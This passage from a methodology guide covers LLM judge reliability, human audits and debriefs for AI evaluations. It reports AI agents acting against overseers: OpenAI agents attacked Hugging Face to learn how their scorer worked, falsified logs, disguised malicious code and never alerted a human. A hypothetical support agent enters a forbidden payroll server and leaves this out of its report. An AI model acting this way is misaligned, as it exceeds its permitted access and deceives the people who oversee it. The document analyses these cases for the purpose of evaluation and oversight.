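Epstein, who founded the wargaming consultancy Long Game Project, used one of its exercises to test how much the method matters. The exercise deals with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Seven roles, including the AI lab, the investigators and a regulator, act over six turns. He used nine games, one for each combination of three standards of evidence and three sets of dice rolls. Each game had 42 actions, all from a fixed script, for a total of 378.

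For each action, the player stated the action's chance of success and gave arguments for and against. The adjudicator turned these into a target for a 20-sided die and a modifier to add to the roll. Epstein then had other adjudicators rule on the same actions with the same rolls. Apart from the change of adjudicator, the only difference was that each judge model saw its own earlier rulings in that game. The players followed a script, so a new ruling couldn't change what they did next. Epstein could therefore trace every changed outcome to the adjudicator, but the experiment can't show how a whole game would have developed.

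The original exercise used rigid rules. If a player claimed a *p* per cent chance of success, the target was

(100 − *p*) ÷ 5 + 1

with the division rounded to a whole number. The modifier was the number of arguments for the action minus the number against, up to three either way, plus an adjustment for the player's resources.

In Epstein's example, a player claims a 60 per cent chance, so the target is 40 ÷ 5 + 1 = 9. The die shows 10 and the modifier is 2, so the total of 12 beats the target and the action succeeds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely on the same action, set a target of 12 with no modifier, so the same roll of 10 failed.

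Under the rules, this action had a 70 per cent chance of success, since any roll of 7 or more would succeed, while Gemini gave it 45 per cent. The two rulings lead to different outcomes only on rolls of 7 to 11, a quarter of all rolls. Adjudicators can therefore disagree about the odds far more often than their disagreement changes an outcome.

### Judges that disagree with themselves

Epstein ran two judge models, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, under semi-rigid and free rules, and then ran them again on the same actions. The table gives the share of outcomes that changed in the second run.

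| What changed | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: Opus ruled again | 2.9 per cent | 15.9 per cent |
| Nothing: Gemini ruled again | 6.1 per cent | 13.5 per cent |
| Gemini replaced Opus | 7.7 per cent | 17.5 per cent |
| Change to expect from such a swap if the two judges differed only by chance | 4.4 per cent | 14.7 per cent |

The last row is roughly the average of the two judges' own rerun rates, which is about how often two judges with identical views would disagree. Swapping the judges changed outcomes only about three percentage points more often than that, and Epstein says nine games are too few to confirm the difference. A company that replaced its free judge and saw 17.5 per cent of outcomes change might attribute the changes to the new model, even though rerunning the old one would have changed nearly as many.

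Semi-rigid rules were bound to make judgments somewhat more consistent, since a judge that starts from a given number has less room to vary. In this exercise, that number came from the player's claim. A test of an AI agent that worked the same way would start from the agent's rating of its own work, which few sponsors would accept. Taking the starting number from a table written by someone else would avoid this problem.

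Copying the rulebook's target doesn't fully explain the consistency, however. Under semi-rigid rules, Gemini kept the target in 92.9 per cent of its rulings and Opus in only 16.4 per cent, yet Opus was more consistent when it ruled again.

A consistent judge can also be consistently wrong, like the Naval War College simulation that underrated aircraft at night.

### Changes that the pass rate hides

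Epstein also formed a panel of four judge models from different developers (Opus, Gemini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6). Each ruled freely without seeing the others' views, and the median of their odds decided the outcome. Under the panel, 279 of the 378 actions succeeded, compared with 271 under the rulebook.

The panel had changed 40 outcomes, despite the apparent close agreement. It turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the changes mostly cancelled out. They may do little harm if the company wants only the support agent's overall failure rate, but a list of runs to investigate will include some of the wrong ones.

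The panel's rulings were also easy to combine badly. In one case, the four judges set targets of 14, 11, 17 and 12 with modifiers of 3, 3, 9 and 6, so the odds they gave were 50, 65, 65 and 75 per cent. They disagreed less than the targets alone suggest. Epstein's first version took the median target and the median modifier separately, which produced pairs of numbers that no judge had chosen. He switched to calculating each judge's odds first and taking the median of those.

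A wide spread of odds within the panel didn't predict which rulings differed from the rulebook, although he had expected it to mark the rulings most likely to change. The panel departed from the rulebook on 9.1 per cent of the actions where its members' odds were closest together and 10.5 per cent of those where they were furthest apart. He never ran the panel a second time, so a wide spread might still predict which rulings the panel would change on a rerun.

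Panel members could also answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. The software would have counted any stated confidence below 0.4 as unsure, but the lowest was 0.56. When a human adjudicator admits she doesn't know, the organisers can find out. They can't rely on these judge models to flag uncertain rulings, so they have to choose which rulings a person should check. Instructions could lead a judge model to answer "not sure" more often, but Epstein doesn't know whether those answers would be meaningful.

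### Counting the rulings behind a finding

Epstein traced each of the exercise's four published findings to the rulings it depended on, and worked out how many of the nine games would have produced it under each adjudicator.

| Finding | Rulings it rests on | Games, as published | Range across the AI adjudicators, including reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A condition on releasing future agents is adopted | 190 | 9 | 8 to 9 |
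| The lab opens part of the incident to outside investigators | 76 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| The next generation of agents resumes its predecessors' work | 15 | 6 | 6 to 9 |
| The investigators admit that an AI's written reasoning may not show why it acted | 11 | 8 | 7 to 8 |

The finding about the next generation of agents was the least stable. It moved up or down every time a judge model ruled a second time. Readers of the original report could not have known that 15 rulings could decide it.

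Epstein hypothesizes that findings resting on few rulings are easier to overturn. The finding in the last row is a reason for caution about this, because it rests on even fewer rulings but never moved by more than one game. A conclusion can safely rest on a single action if nearly every adjudicator gives that action excellent odds. Counting the rulings is a quick way to find the conclusions that need checking, and the odds behind each ruling then show how close it was.

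Epstein wants every AI-judged evaluation to publish an "adjudication statement". It would cover:

- the method, including whether the judge may depart from the rubric or abstain
- the exact judge model, its settings and the software around it
- the rubric and the order in which the judge saw the cases
- how often different judges agreed
- how much of the score, or of its variation, depends on the judge
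- any human audit, with its size and the rate of disagreement
- the number of rulings behind each main conclusion
- the share of rulings that change when the same judge rules again.

Only the last item needs extra runs. For the fifth, he suggests letting a program score whatever it can check. If the judge then controls 15 per cent of the total score, replacing the judge can change the total by at most that much, though this could still reorder two agents with similar scores.

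In his own statement, he didn't record the exact versions of the judge models or their temperature, the setting that controls how random their answers are. He wrote "None" in the entry for human audit.

### How well judge models match people

The missing audit is the experiment's most serious limitation. Nobody knows the correct outcome of an invented action, and no human adjudicators ruled on these 378 actions. Epstein can therefore show that a ruling changed but not whether it improved or worsened, so his results don't settle whether the rulebook or the panel is better.

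The evidence also comes from only one scenario and two main judge models. The reruns came six weeks after the first runs, so updates to the models may account for some of the changes. Epstein hasn't yet tried the four methods on ordinary grading of AI systems' work. The preprint has had no peer review, and Epstein was testing his own project's exercise and could profit if more people adopted these methods. He discloses that Claude wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the text, which he then revised. One of the judges was also a Claude model. Someone else should repeat the experiment before organisers rely on its exact percentages.

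Other researchers have compared judge models with people, mostly to find out which judge to use. According to Epstein's summary, Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80 per cent of the time on a set of chatbot questions. But choosing the better of two chatbot answers differs from deciding whether a long log shows a breach. In 2026 Chen and colleagues found that judge models were inconsistent across different kinds of long text, which averaged over 9,000 tokens (word fragments), a length an agent's log can easily reach.

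High agreement can also mislead. Thakur and colleagues (2025) showed that it can hide large differences in the scores judges give. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that the same verdicts can produce very different agreement figures, depending on how researchers treat ties, abstentions and invalid answers. Roy and colleagues (2026) found that judges can agree closely while using a rubric that is easy to exploit.

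Human judgements in red-teaming are an uncertain standard for a judge model. The raters in Google DeepMind's study often disagreed about whether a chatbot had broken a rule, so a judge model that matched one of them perfectly would still have contradicted others. Organisers should report both how often two people agree on their cases and how often the judge agrees with each of them. If two people agree on 85 per cent of cases and the judge agrees with each on 83 per cent, replacing one person with the judge makes little difference to consistency. If the judge agrees with each on only 60 per cent, it is probably applying a different standard.

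### Judge models in games

Snow Globe, an early system described in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024), let a language model run a whole game. To adjudicate, the model received the history of the game and the players' latest plans, with the instruction to "weave these plans into a cohesive narrative" of the next month. It had no table of outcomes, and the prompt didn't ask for odds. Adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the prompt was enough to make the model produce riots and other events that no player had ordered.

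In one test, the leaders of two invented countries, both played by a model, wanted the same province. When both were instructed to avoid war at all costs, fighting broke out in one game out of 20. It broke out in four games when one leader was peaceful and the other was willing to go to war, and in 14 when both were warlike. Hogan and Brennen took this as evidence that players' personalities affect the outcome. But a model also decided the results of the leaders' plans, so we can't tell from the test how many of the wars came from the leaders and how many from the adjudicator.

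Weak rulings usually repeated the previous turn or invented plans for the players. The second fault is worse, because an adjudicator who makes up a player's orders has taken that player's turn. An adjudicator does need to invent events, and Hogan and Brennen argue that a model that never invented anything would be useless for open-ended games. But the players' orders are already in the record, so a second check could compare each ruling with them. Snow Globe also allowed a person to take over as moderator.

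By 2026 people were playing against each other in games with an AI adjudicator. In Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?*, a player describes leading the United States through a zombie outbreak and finishing second. He had already played the scenario with human adjudicators. In the first turn, he offered American states $3 trillion if they accepted federal control of the response, and proposed a joint task force with South-East Asian countries. The next turn's news reported that the money faced "turbulence" and that the task force had gone ahead. He then tried the same approach with the African Union, and it worked again.

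The headlines show that the adjudication took account of his actual proposals. They don't show whether the task force had a 55 or a 95 per cent chance of success, or whether a rerun would have produced the same news. This hardly matters for an evening's competition, but an analyst who wanted to draw conclusions about American alliances would need the odds and the reasons for each ruling.

War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes a War College exercise in which faculty members adjudicated with help from a language model. Students submitted a map and a written plan, usually five to ten pages long, and briefed the faculty for half an hour. The faculty then ruled on the moves and gave each team feedback. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), a practitioner's article, recommends the same division of work, in which AI drafts rulings and a person decides.

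### More technology and more staff at Global 21

The US Naval War College's Global 21 shows how much time and labour this kind of help can require. More than 700 people took part in the game, which ran for nine 20-hour days. In *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk call it the largest and most sophisticated game in the college's history. A simulation called Virtual Wizard helped adjudicate whether each side could find and track some of the other's ships. Separate AI tools, including one called MAGE, helped analyse the game while it was under way. The game is therefore evidence about simulation in adjudication and AI in analysis, but not about language models that make rulings.

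The simulation improved the detection results but increased the number of people the game needed. It required exact courses, speeds and positions, but the commanders were making decisions about whole fleets. The organisers therefore had a few players serve as "Battle Watch" officers, who made minute-by-minute choices for the commanders as the simulation ran. Analysts had to work out which decisions came from the commanders and which from the watch. The college also needed people to operate the simulation, and experts who could tell whether its results made military sense. Compton and colleagues warn that designers may start fitting a game's turns to the time a simulation needs, instead of to the question the game should answer.

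The AI tools were better at describing events than at judging which ones mattered. A tool might report that a ship sank but miss that the loss left a supply route open two turns later. Some of the difficulty came from the records. Adjudicators described the same engagement using hull numbers, abbreviations and names, and evidence about one decision might be spread over slides, spreadsheets and notes. The proposed remedy is one identifier for each unit and a dated record linking each decision, its reason and its outcome. This would also help human analysts. These results apply to the tools available on a secure military network, and other tools might do better.

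The lesson about staff also applies to judge models. If a judge model rules on 3,000 runs of the support agent, the company saves 600 hours of reading, but someone still has to prepare the logs, write the rubric, test the judge and check a sample. That work is worthwhile for 3,000 runs but probably not for 30.

### Which rulings to give a model

Judge models are best suited to cases where a written rule applies and the log contains the evidence. For example, a judge model could check whether the agent's final report mentioned every server it had used. A person can verify the answer in a minute, and the model can apply the same question to thousands of runs. It can also draft rulings, point to the relevant lines of the log, or give a second opinion on a case a person has already decided.

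A model can rule freely in a training game or an early trial where any plausible outcome is acceptable. Even there, it should state the odds before the dice roll so the players can object.

A tested simulation is a better choice than a language model for questions of physics, such as which radar can detect which ship. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, suggest running such simulations before a game and giving adjudicators the results as a table, which avoids much of the delay during play.

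A person should make the final ruling when one mistake could decide the answer to the sponsor's question, when the agent does something the rubric's author did not foresee, or when people disagree about values. A judge model will answer a question about values, but the company's managers have to defend the answer. Where possible, organisers should also avoid a judge from the same family as the model under test, because Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models tend to favour their own text.

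### How a person should audit the judge

Suppose the judge model grades 1,000 runs of the support agent and marks 50 as failures. An auditor should read those 50 and a random sample of the other 950, say 100, to find failures the judge missed.

If she confirms 40 of the 50 and finds two failures among the 100, the judge probably missed failures in about 2 per cent of the 950 runs, or 19. The real total would then be about 59, of which the judge caught two-thirds. But this estimate is based on only two missed failures, and the true number of misses could be from about 2 to 67, so she should read more runs before the company quotes a failure rate.

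If only a few rulings support a main conclusion, she should also check all of them. A random sample of 40 from the 378 rulings in Epstein's experiment would include, on average, fewer than two of the 15 that support the finding about the next generation of agents. Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 actions without seeing the AI's rulings, which would be a useful but small first comparison with people. If they disagreed with the AI on four of the 40, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 3 to 24 per cent.

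The auditor can also check a third group, the rulings that change when the judge runs twice. At the rates Epstein measured, a free judge would change about 150 of 1,000 rulings and a semi-rigid one between 30 and 60, so a tighter rubric could save her a lot of work. Reruns won't reveal a mistake the judge makes every time, so the auditor still needs the random sample.

**Should the auditor see the model's verdict?** If the company wants the audit to measure how well the model judges, the auditor should rule before seeing the model's verdict. The 2025 article on technology in wargames warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without question. Players who would dispute an umpire's ruling that a carrier has sunk may accept the same result from a simulation. An auditor who reads a confident, well-written ruling first may likewise look for reasons to agree with it.

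The organisers should mix the flagged and unflagged runs, because hiding the verdict from the reviewer achieves little if she knows that every case she sees is a suspected failure. The analysts at Global 21 took a similar precaution when they kept MAGE's findings separate from their own and compared the two afterwards.

Hiding the judge's verdict can also keep the auditor from seeing evidence she missed, such as a line deep in a long log that she skipped when tired. After recording her ruling, she should therefore read the judge's reasons and decide whether to change it. The record should keep her first and final rulings. If the aim is only to get one urgent case right, and not to measure the judge, she can look at everything from the start.

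When the human auditor and the model judge disagree, the auditor's ruling shouldn't automatically replace the judge's, because she can be wrong too. The log can settle disputes about facts, as it can between two human raters. For any other dispute, a second person should rule without seeing either answer. If the two people agree, their ruling stands and the case counts as an error by the judge. If they disagree, the rubric is probably unclear, and its owner has to decide what it means.

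The company should then correct the rubric and run the judge again on all 1,000 runs. This is one advantage of a judge model, since few human panels would agree to start again. The company should test the corrected judge on runs the auditor hasn't yet read, because agreement on the old sample may show only that someone adjusted the rubric to fit that sample.

Before the audit, the company should also decide how many errors it will tolerate. It might accept a few false alarms about politeness but no missed logins to payroll. If the judge exceeds the limit on one kind of case, people should take over those rulings, and the judge can keep the others.

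## How a debrief works, and how to debrief a model

An auditor can confirm that the support agent broke into payroll and that the judge model correctly classified this as a failure. The debrief is meant to find out why the agent used the password and why the defenders let it carry on. The facilitator can ask the defenders, but asking the agent is much less useful.

### The hot wash, the review and the report

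People often use "hot wash", "after-action review" and "debrief" for the same meeting, but it helps to distinguish them. A hot wash is a quick discussion straight after play, while everyone is still in the room. It captures details people would forget by the next morning, such as who phoned whom. Nobody has read the logs yet, so any explanation offered is a guess.

An after-action review is longer and takes place once the staff have put together a timeline. The participants use the review to work out what happened and why. The written report comes last and goes to the sponsor, who may not have been there.

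The training company Thayer Leadership warns, on its page *After-Action Reviews (AARs) as a “Force Multiplier”*, that anyone who turns the review into a report has missed the point. That is fair for training, where the participants themselves have to do better next time. But the US Army War College runs wargames to inform senior leaders' decisions, and its *Strategic Wargaming Series Handbook* (Markley, 2015) treats the published report as the end of the process. The support-agent exercise needs both a discussion and a report, because the defenders will learn from the discussion and the head of IT will use the report to make a decision.

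The War College normally forbids players and report writers to attribute a remark to any person or organisation. People speak more freely under this rule, but analysts still need to notice when the same player gives two conflicting reasons. They can replace names with codes, although a player with a unique role, such as the only payroll manager in the room, will still be identifiable.

### A review, step by step

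The facilitator starts by reading what the team intended from its written plan, because people who describe their aims afterwards may adjust them to fit what they did. In this invented run, the defenders planned to open any payroll alert within five minutes and to phone the duty manager before stopping the agent.

The next step is to agree on what happened. AHRQ's *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, an American government checklist for medical teams, also has the leader recap the key events. For the payroll login, the timeline might read:

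- 10:40: the agent logs in to payroll and an alert goes out.
- 10:43: the agent reports the ticket closed.
- 10:52: a defender opens the alert.
- 10:58: she marks it harmless.

The defender objects that she opened the alert as soon as she saw it. The facilitator shouldn't tell her that the log proves her wrong, because it records when the system sent the alert, but not when it appeared on her screen. A colleague remembers her saying that she would check with payroll, but she remembers asking him to do it.

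The facilitator then asks why these accounts differ. An engineer can test whether the screen refreshes late. Nobody can recover the exact words of the conversation, but the disagreement shows that neither defender thought the call to payroll was their job. If the facilitator had settled on one version to save time, the company would have missed this.

Finally, the group discusses what to keep and what to change. AHRQ advises teams to reinforce what went well and avoid blaming individuals. The defender had written down why she marked the alert harmless, a practice worth keeping because the next shift could use her note to reopen the case. The alert contained only an account name, so the defenders propose adding the server name and the ticket the agent was working on.

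### Reasons first, outcomes second

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This is called hindsight bias, and it also affects what they remember thinking. Once the defender learns that the login was a break-in, she may sincerely remember having doubts about it at the time, even if she had none.

Rank can distort memory in a similar way. If the director of security begins the review by saying that everyone took the login for a routine backup, an analyst who had a different reason may keep quiet. After hearing the director's version a few times, she may no longer be sure of her own.

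The remedy is to collect players' reasons before anyone reveals the outcome. At 10:58 the defender could write on a card that she is 80 per cent sure the login is harmless, because the agent's account logs in to servers all day. If two hours later she remembers the odds as fifty-fifty, the analysts still have the original figure and can see that her reason was sensible given what she knew. Markley adds that players' reasons may reveal a real decision that somebody outside the game needs to make.

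Filling in a card takes a minute and may make defenders more careful than they would be at work. The facilitator should therefore ask for only a few, including some about harmless alerts. If the facilitator asked for cards only after a break-in, the defenders would soon learn that a request meant a break-in had happened.

### How strong is the evidence?

Debriefing is supported by much stronger evidence than most advice about facilitators. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples from 31 studies, covering 2,136 individuals or teams. They counted a session as a debrief only if participants took an active part, discussed specific events, drew on more than one source of information, and met to improve rather than to be judged.

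On average, debriefing raised performance by 0.67 standard deviations compared with a control condition. Three studies had unusually large effects, and without them the average falls to 0.54. The average session lasted 18 minutes, and longer sessions did not clearly work better. Studies that used video or similar aids had about the same results as those that didn't.

The paper describes the average effect as a 25 per cent improvement. Its percentages match a conversion from standard deviations into percentiles. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.67 standard deviations moves an average team from the middle of the undebriefed teams to a point above about 75 per cent of them, a rise of about 25 percentile points. The 25 per cent figure doesn't mean that a team that used to catch 20 break-ins will now catch 25.

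A later meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur found a somewhat larger effect of 0.79, according to Muñoz et al. (2022). But many of the underlying studies did not randomly assign people to debriefs. The Australian Catholic University rates the overall quality of the 2013 evidence as modest because the studies varied in quality and their results differed widely.

It is less clear whether a debrief needs a facilitator. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect of 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without one, but the lower figure comes from only two samples with 53 participants. When they removed the three extreme studies, the 0.75 fell to 0.53.

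In *Within-team debriefing vs. instructor-led debriefing for simulation-based education*, Boet, Bould and colleagues (2013) put 120 people, in 40 operating-room teams, through a simulated crisis before and after a debrief. The teams improved whether an instructor led the debrief or they ran it themselves, with no significant difference between the two methods (P = 0.52).

This doesn't prove that the methods work equally well. A simple comparison of 20 teams with 20 others has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is around 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the average effect of debriefing. But the study does suggest that a company without a trained facilitator should still hold a debrief.

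### Training and discovery

These results apply most directly to exercises that train people. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes "learning" wargames, which train players, from "discovery" wargames, which investigate a problem. It quotes 1966 advice from Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College that a game should have one of these as its main objective.

A training debrief succeeds if the team does better next time, but when an exercise is meant to discover something, the debrief's explanation also has to be correct. Suppose the defenders agree that they missed the login because the alert was grey. The company makes payroll alerts red, and the defenders catch the next one. The debrief has improved their performance, even if the real cause was that nobody knew who should phone payroll.

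The meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli measured only performance, so it can't show how often teams reach the wrong explanation. It also left out sessions whose main purpose was to judge people. The experts surveyed in *Expert-derived recommendations for designing and facilitating tabletop crisis exercises* agreed that a good debrief is critical, but they were giving an opinion about exercises in general.

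Someone could test this by planting ten events in an exercise, such as a delayed alert and a misleading phone call. Half the teams would write individual accounts before discussing them, and the other half would go straight to discussion. The researchers would count how many planted events each team identified and how many causes it invented.

### What a model can't tell you afterwards

A language model normally doesn't learn from a run as a person does. All its information about the run is in the text it is working with, which includes its brief, the results of its actions and any notes it has kept. Once the organisers close the session and clear its notes, the model has no memory of the run.

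Facilitators can paste the log into a new session and ask the model why it logged in to payroll. It will usually answer, but only by reading the log as an outsider would. Even if the original session is still open, the model's explanation is new text written after the event, and it may be correct or only plausible.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is closer to the defender's card because it comes before the outcome, but it may leave out something that influenced the choice. An agent might write "I need to check the pay date" and not mention that an earlier ticket had praised it for working fast.

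Several kinds of evidence can together replace the interview. The log shows what the agent did. The order of its actions can rule out some explanations. For example, an agent that logged in to payroll before it opened the ticket can't have found the password in the ticket. Reruns with one condition changed can show what made a difference. The model's own explanation is useful as a lead to check in one of these ways.

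Giving the same log to an unrelated model is also useful, because if both models give the same reason, the company may have learned only what any reader would guess from the log.

Before asking anything, the organisers should save the exact version of the model, its settings and the whole test environment, because nobody can rerun the exercise without them.

### Investigating the Hugging Face agents

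The most detailed public attempt to debrief AI agents concerns the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the three investigators' six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free access to its models.

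The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden flag. They were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store, and about 700 joined the attack.

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't question the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

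OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete these were, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned Hugging Face. They could find the author of only three of those 15 in the transcripts, and OpenAI later found three more, so most of the activity was missing from the transcripts.

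OpenAI then provided a larger set, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and thought they had identified the author of six more. Organisers of a smaller exercise could run the same check by picking, say, 50 entries from the payroll server's log and seeing whether each one appears in the agent's transcript.

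The transcripts still had gaps, partly because the agents' computers sometimes reset and wiped recent activity. One agent found messages it had written before a reset and noted that it didn't remember sending them. Interviewing the agent about those messages would have been no use, but they were still on the board.

In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had also falsified the record, either by making it show a different command from the one that ran or by altering the output. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler cases. A log is strong evidence only if the agent can't change it, so organisers should keep a second copy on a machine the agent can't reach.

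Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they did not need to attack Hugging Face to get the answers. Their written reasoning shows that they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag by a forbidden route. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

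To see how common this motive was, the investigators had an AI model label the reasons for joining given by 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or passwords | 66 |
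| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labeled understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or earlier attempts as the main motive for about 30. The investigators didn't check these labels in detail. They say the two motives are hard to separate, because an agent might look for earlier attempts to see how the scorer had marked them.

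The agents' actions give the explanation some independent support. One leading agent told other agents to look inside Hugging Face for any link to the test's target programs, and seemed to abandon the search when they found none. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time instead.

There is more direct evidence that agents knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The AI search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

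The debrief had weak points. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, although it had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under the label "isolated diagnostics", and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

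They expect that other errors remain, and are less sure of their conclusions than they would be about a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cuts the report mentions.

The biggest gap is the lack of reruns. Because the research model was switched off, nobody could restart the same agents, tell them that the scorer checks only the flag, and see whether they still attacked Hugging Face. If the attacks stopped, the explanation about the scorer would be much better supported.

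Reruns could also help with a disagreement about the agents' apparent loyalty to one another. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. After one investigator published a personal account on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a reader replied that there might be a simpler explanation: the system was trying hard to finish its task, and communication and concealment had become useful ways of doing that.

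The sacrifices are weaker evidence against this than they seem, because many of the agents that made them thought they had already seen the flag and would fail anyway. One with plenty of time left wrote that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" before agreeing to end its run. Such an agent had little to lose by helping the group. An OpenAI researcher also said that the agents' training had included some cooperation with other agents, which could explain why they followed one another's requests. Researchers could vary whether an agent can still pass its own task and measure how often it helps others in each case.

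### Debriefing the support agent

The payroll break-in is a much smaller case, so a person can read the whole log. Suppose the brief told the agent to stay out of payroll. At 10:36, the agent opened a ticket about an employee's pay date. It then tried the staff portal, which denied it access at 10:38. It wrote "Portal unavailable. The ticket includes a login", and logged in to payroll at 10:40.

| Claim | Evidence | How far it goes |
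|---|---|---|
| The agent's account read a payroll record | The payroll server's own log, which the agent can't edit | Proves it |
| The agent took the password from the ticket | It opened the ticket first, and nothing else it read contained the password | Close to proof |
| It used payroll because the portal refused access | The order of events and the agent's written reasoning | Suggests it |
| It ignored the ban on payroll | The ban is in the brief, but its reasoning never mentions it | Leaves it open |
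| It tried to hide the login | The final report doesn't mention payroll | Suggests it weakly |

The company can test the third claim by running the same tickets 50 times with the portal refusing access and 50 times with it working. Suppose the agent enters payroll in 12 runs when the portal refuses and in three when it works. The difference is 18 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 32. The refusal probably contributes to the break-ins, but it isn't the only cause, because the agent also enters payroll in three runs with a working portal.

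The organisers can repeat the ban just before the agent opens the ticket. If the break-ins stop, the agent may have lost track of an instruction it had read much earlier. If they continue, a reminder won't be enough, and the company needs a technical barrier.

To test for concealment, the organisers can add a line to the report form asking the agent to list every server it used. If the agent then includes the payroll server, it probably left it out before because nobody had asked. If it lists the other servers in run after run but omits payroll, the evidence for concealment is much stronger.

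The company can still ask the agent for an explanation and check that explanation in the same way. If the agent says the ticket was urgent, for example, the organisers can mark the ticket "no hurry" and rerun the case.

The defenders should see this evidence at the review. Someone will probably say that the agent "wanted" the payroll data, and the facilitator can ask which line of the log shows that. The defenders may also notice things the analysts missed, such as that nobody can get into the portal at 10:38 because it restarts then.

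### Looking after the participants

A debrief about what went wrong can be hard on the people involved, and some exercises are themselves distressing. Red-teamers may spend hours getting a model to produce abuse, threats or instructions for suicide. Raters and auditors read the same material in the transcripts, often without having chosen the topic.

Organisers should describe the material before people sign up and let anyone skip a topic without giving a reason. They can limit the hours spent on the worst topics and offer a private conversation with someone qualified to help. A red-teamer who has played an abuser all morning may also want reassurance that colleagues know the words were part of the job.

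A facilitator shouldn't use an after-action review to treat distress. In psychological debriefing, a group talks through a traumatic event to prevent lasting harm. A 2002 Cochrane review found it ineffective, though some researchers argue that many of the studies left out important parts of the method. Nobody should have to relive upsetting material in front of colleagues to complete the exercise.

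The organisers may have deceived the defenders, for example by leading them to believe that the tickets came from real employees or that the agent had already passed its safety tests. The organisers need to find out why the defenders acted as they did before revealing the truth, but should not leave the defenders deceived overnight. The defenders can spend ten minutes writing their accounts, and then the facilitator should tell them everything before the hot wash begins.

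The facilitator should explain what was invented, why the exercise needed the deception and who approved it. The defenders should hear this before their managers discuss the results, and they should have a chance to object to the use of their words in the report. If a defender feels foolish for trusting the agent's message that the ticket was closed, he can show her that the message contained no sign of the login. If another team caught it, he shouldn't claim that nobody could have.

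The facilitator must also say exactly when the exercise ended. A defender who has just learned that the morning's alerts were staged may assume the next one is too. If she changed a real password or warned a real customer during the exercise, someone has to fix that before she goes home.

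## From exercise results to decisions

After the exercise, the head of IT has to decide whether the support agent may handle payroll tickets. She has a log, a set of rulings and notes from the debrief. Someone has to turn these into advice, and if they overstate the evidence, even a well-run exercise can lead to a bad decision.

### From an observation to a recommendation

The recorded observation about the missed alert is that a defender opened it after 12 minutes and marked it harmless. The interpretation adds a reason, such as that she couldn't tell which server the alert concerned because it gave only an account name. If the report merges the two into "the alert was unclear", a reader can't tell that the delay is a fact and the unclear wording is the analyst's opinion.

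The analyst then states how confident she is in the interpretation, and why. Here her confidence should be low, because only one shift handled one alert of this kind. Authors can easily overrate evidence they have worked on for months, so it helps to have an outsider read the draft. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a survey about use of the model, and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

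The analyst lists the other explanations from the debrief, which were a late screen refresh and confusion over who should phone payroll. If the report mentions only the alert's wording, the company may pay for better alerts and still miss the next login. But when all three repairs are cheap, making them all is more sensible than investigating further.

The options should include doing nothing, with the likely cost of each. Finally, the recommendation should name an owner and a date, so that someone has to act on it and the company can check whether they did. Instead of "improve the alerts", for example, it could require the head of monitoring to add the server name by 1 March and stage another login the week after.

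### Four claims that need different evidence

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| This can happen | The agent can enter payroll with a password from a ticket | One well-recorded run |
| This happens often | It does so in about a quarter of runs when the staff portal refuses access | Repeated runs |
| This caused that | The refusal makes a break-in more likely | Repeated runs that differ only in whether the portal refuses |
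| This will happen | The agent will break into the real payroll server this year | Repeated runs, plus evidence from outside the exercise |

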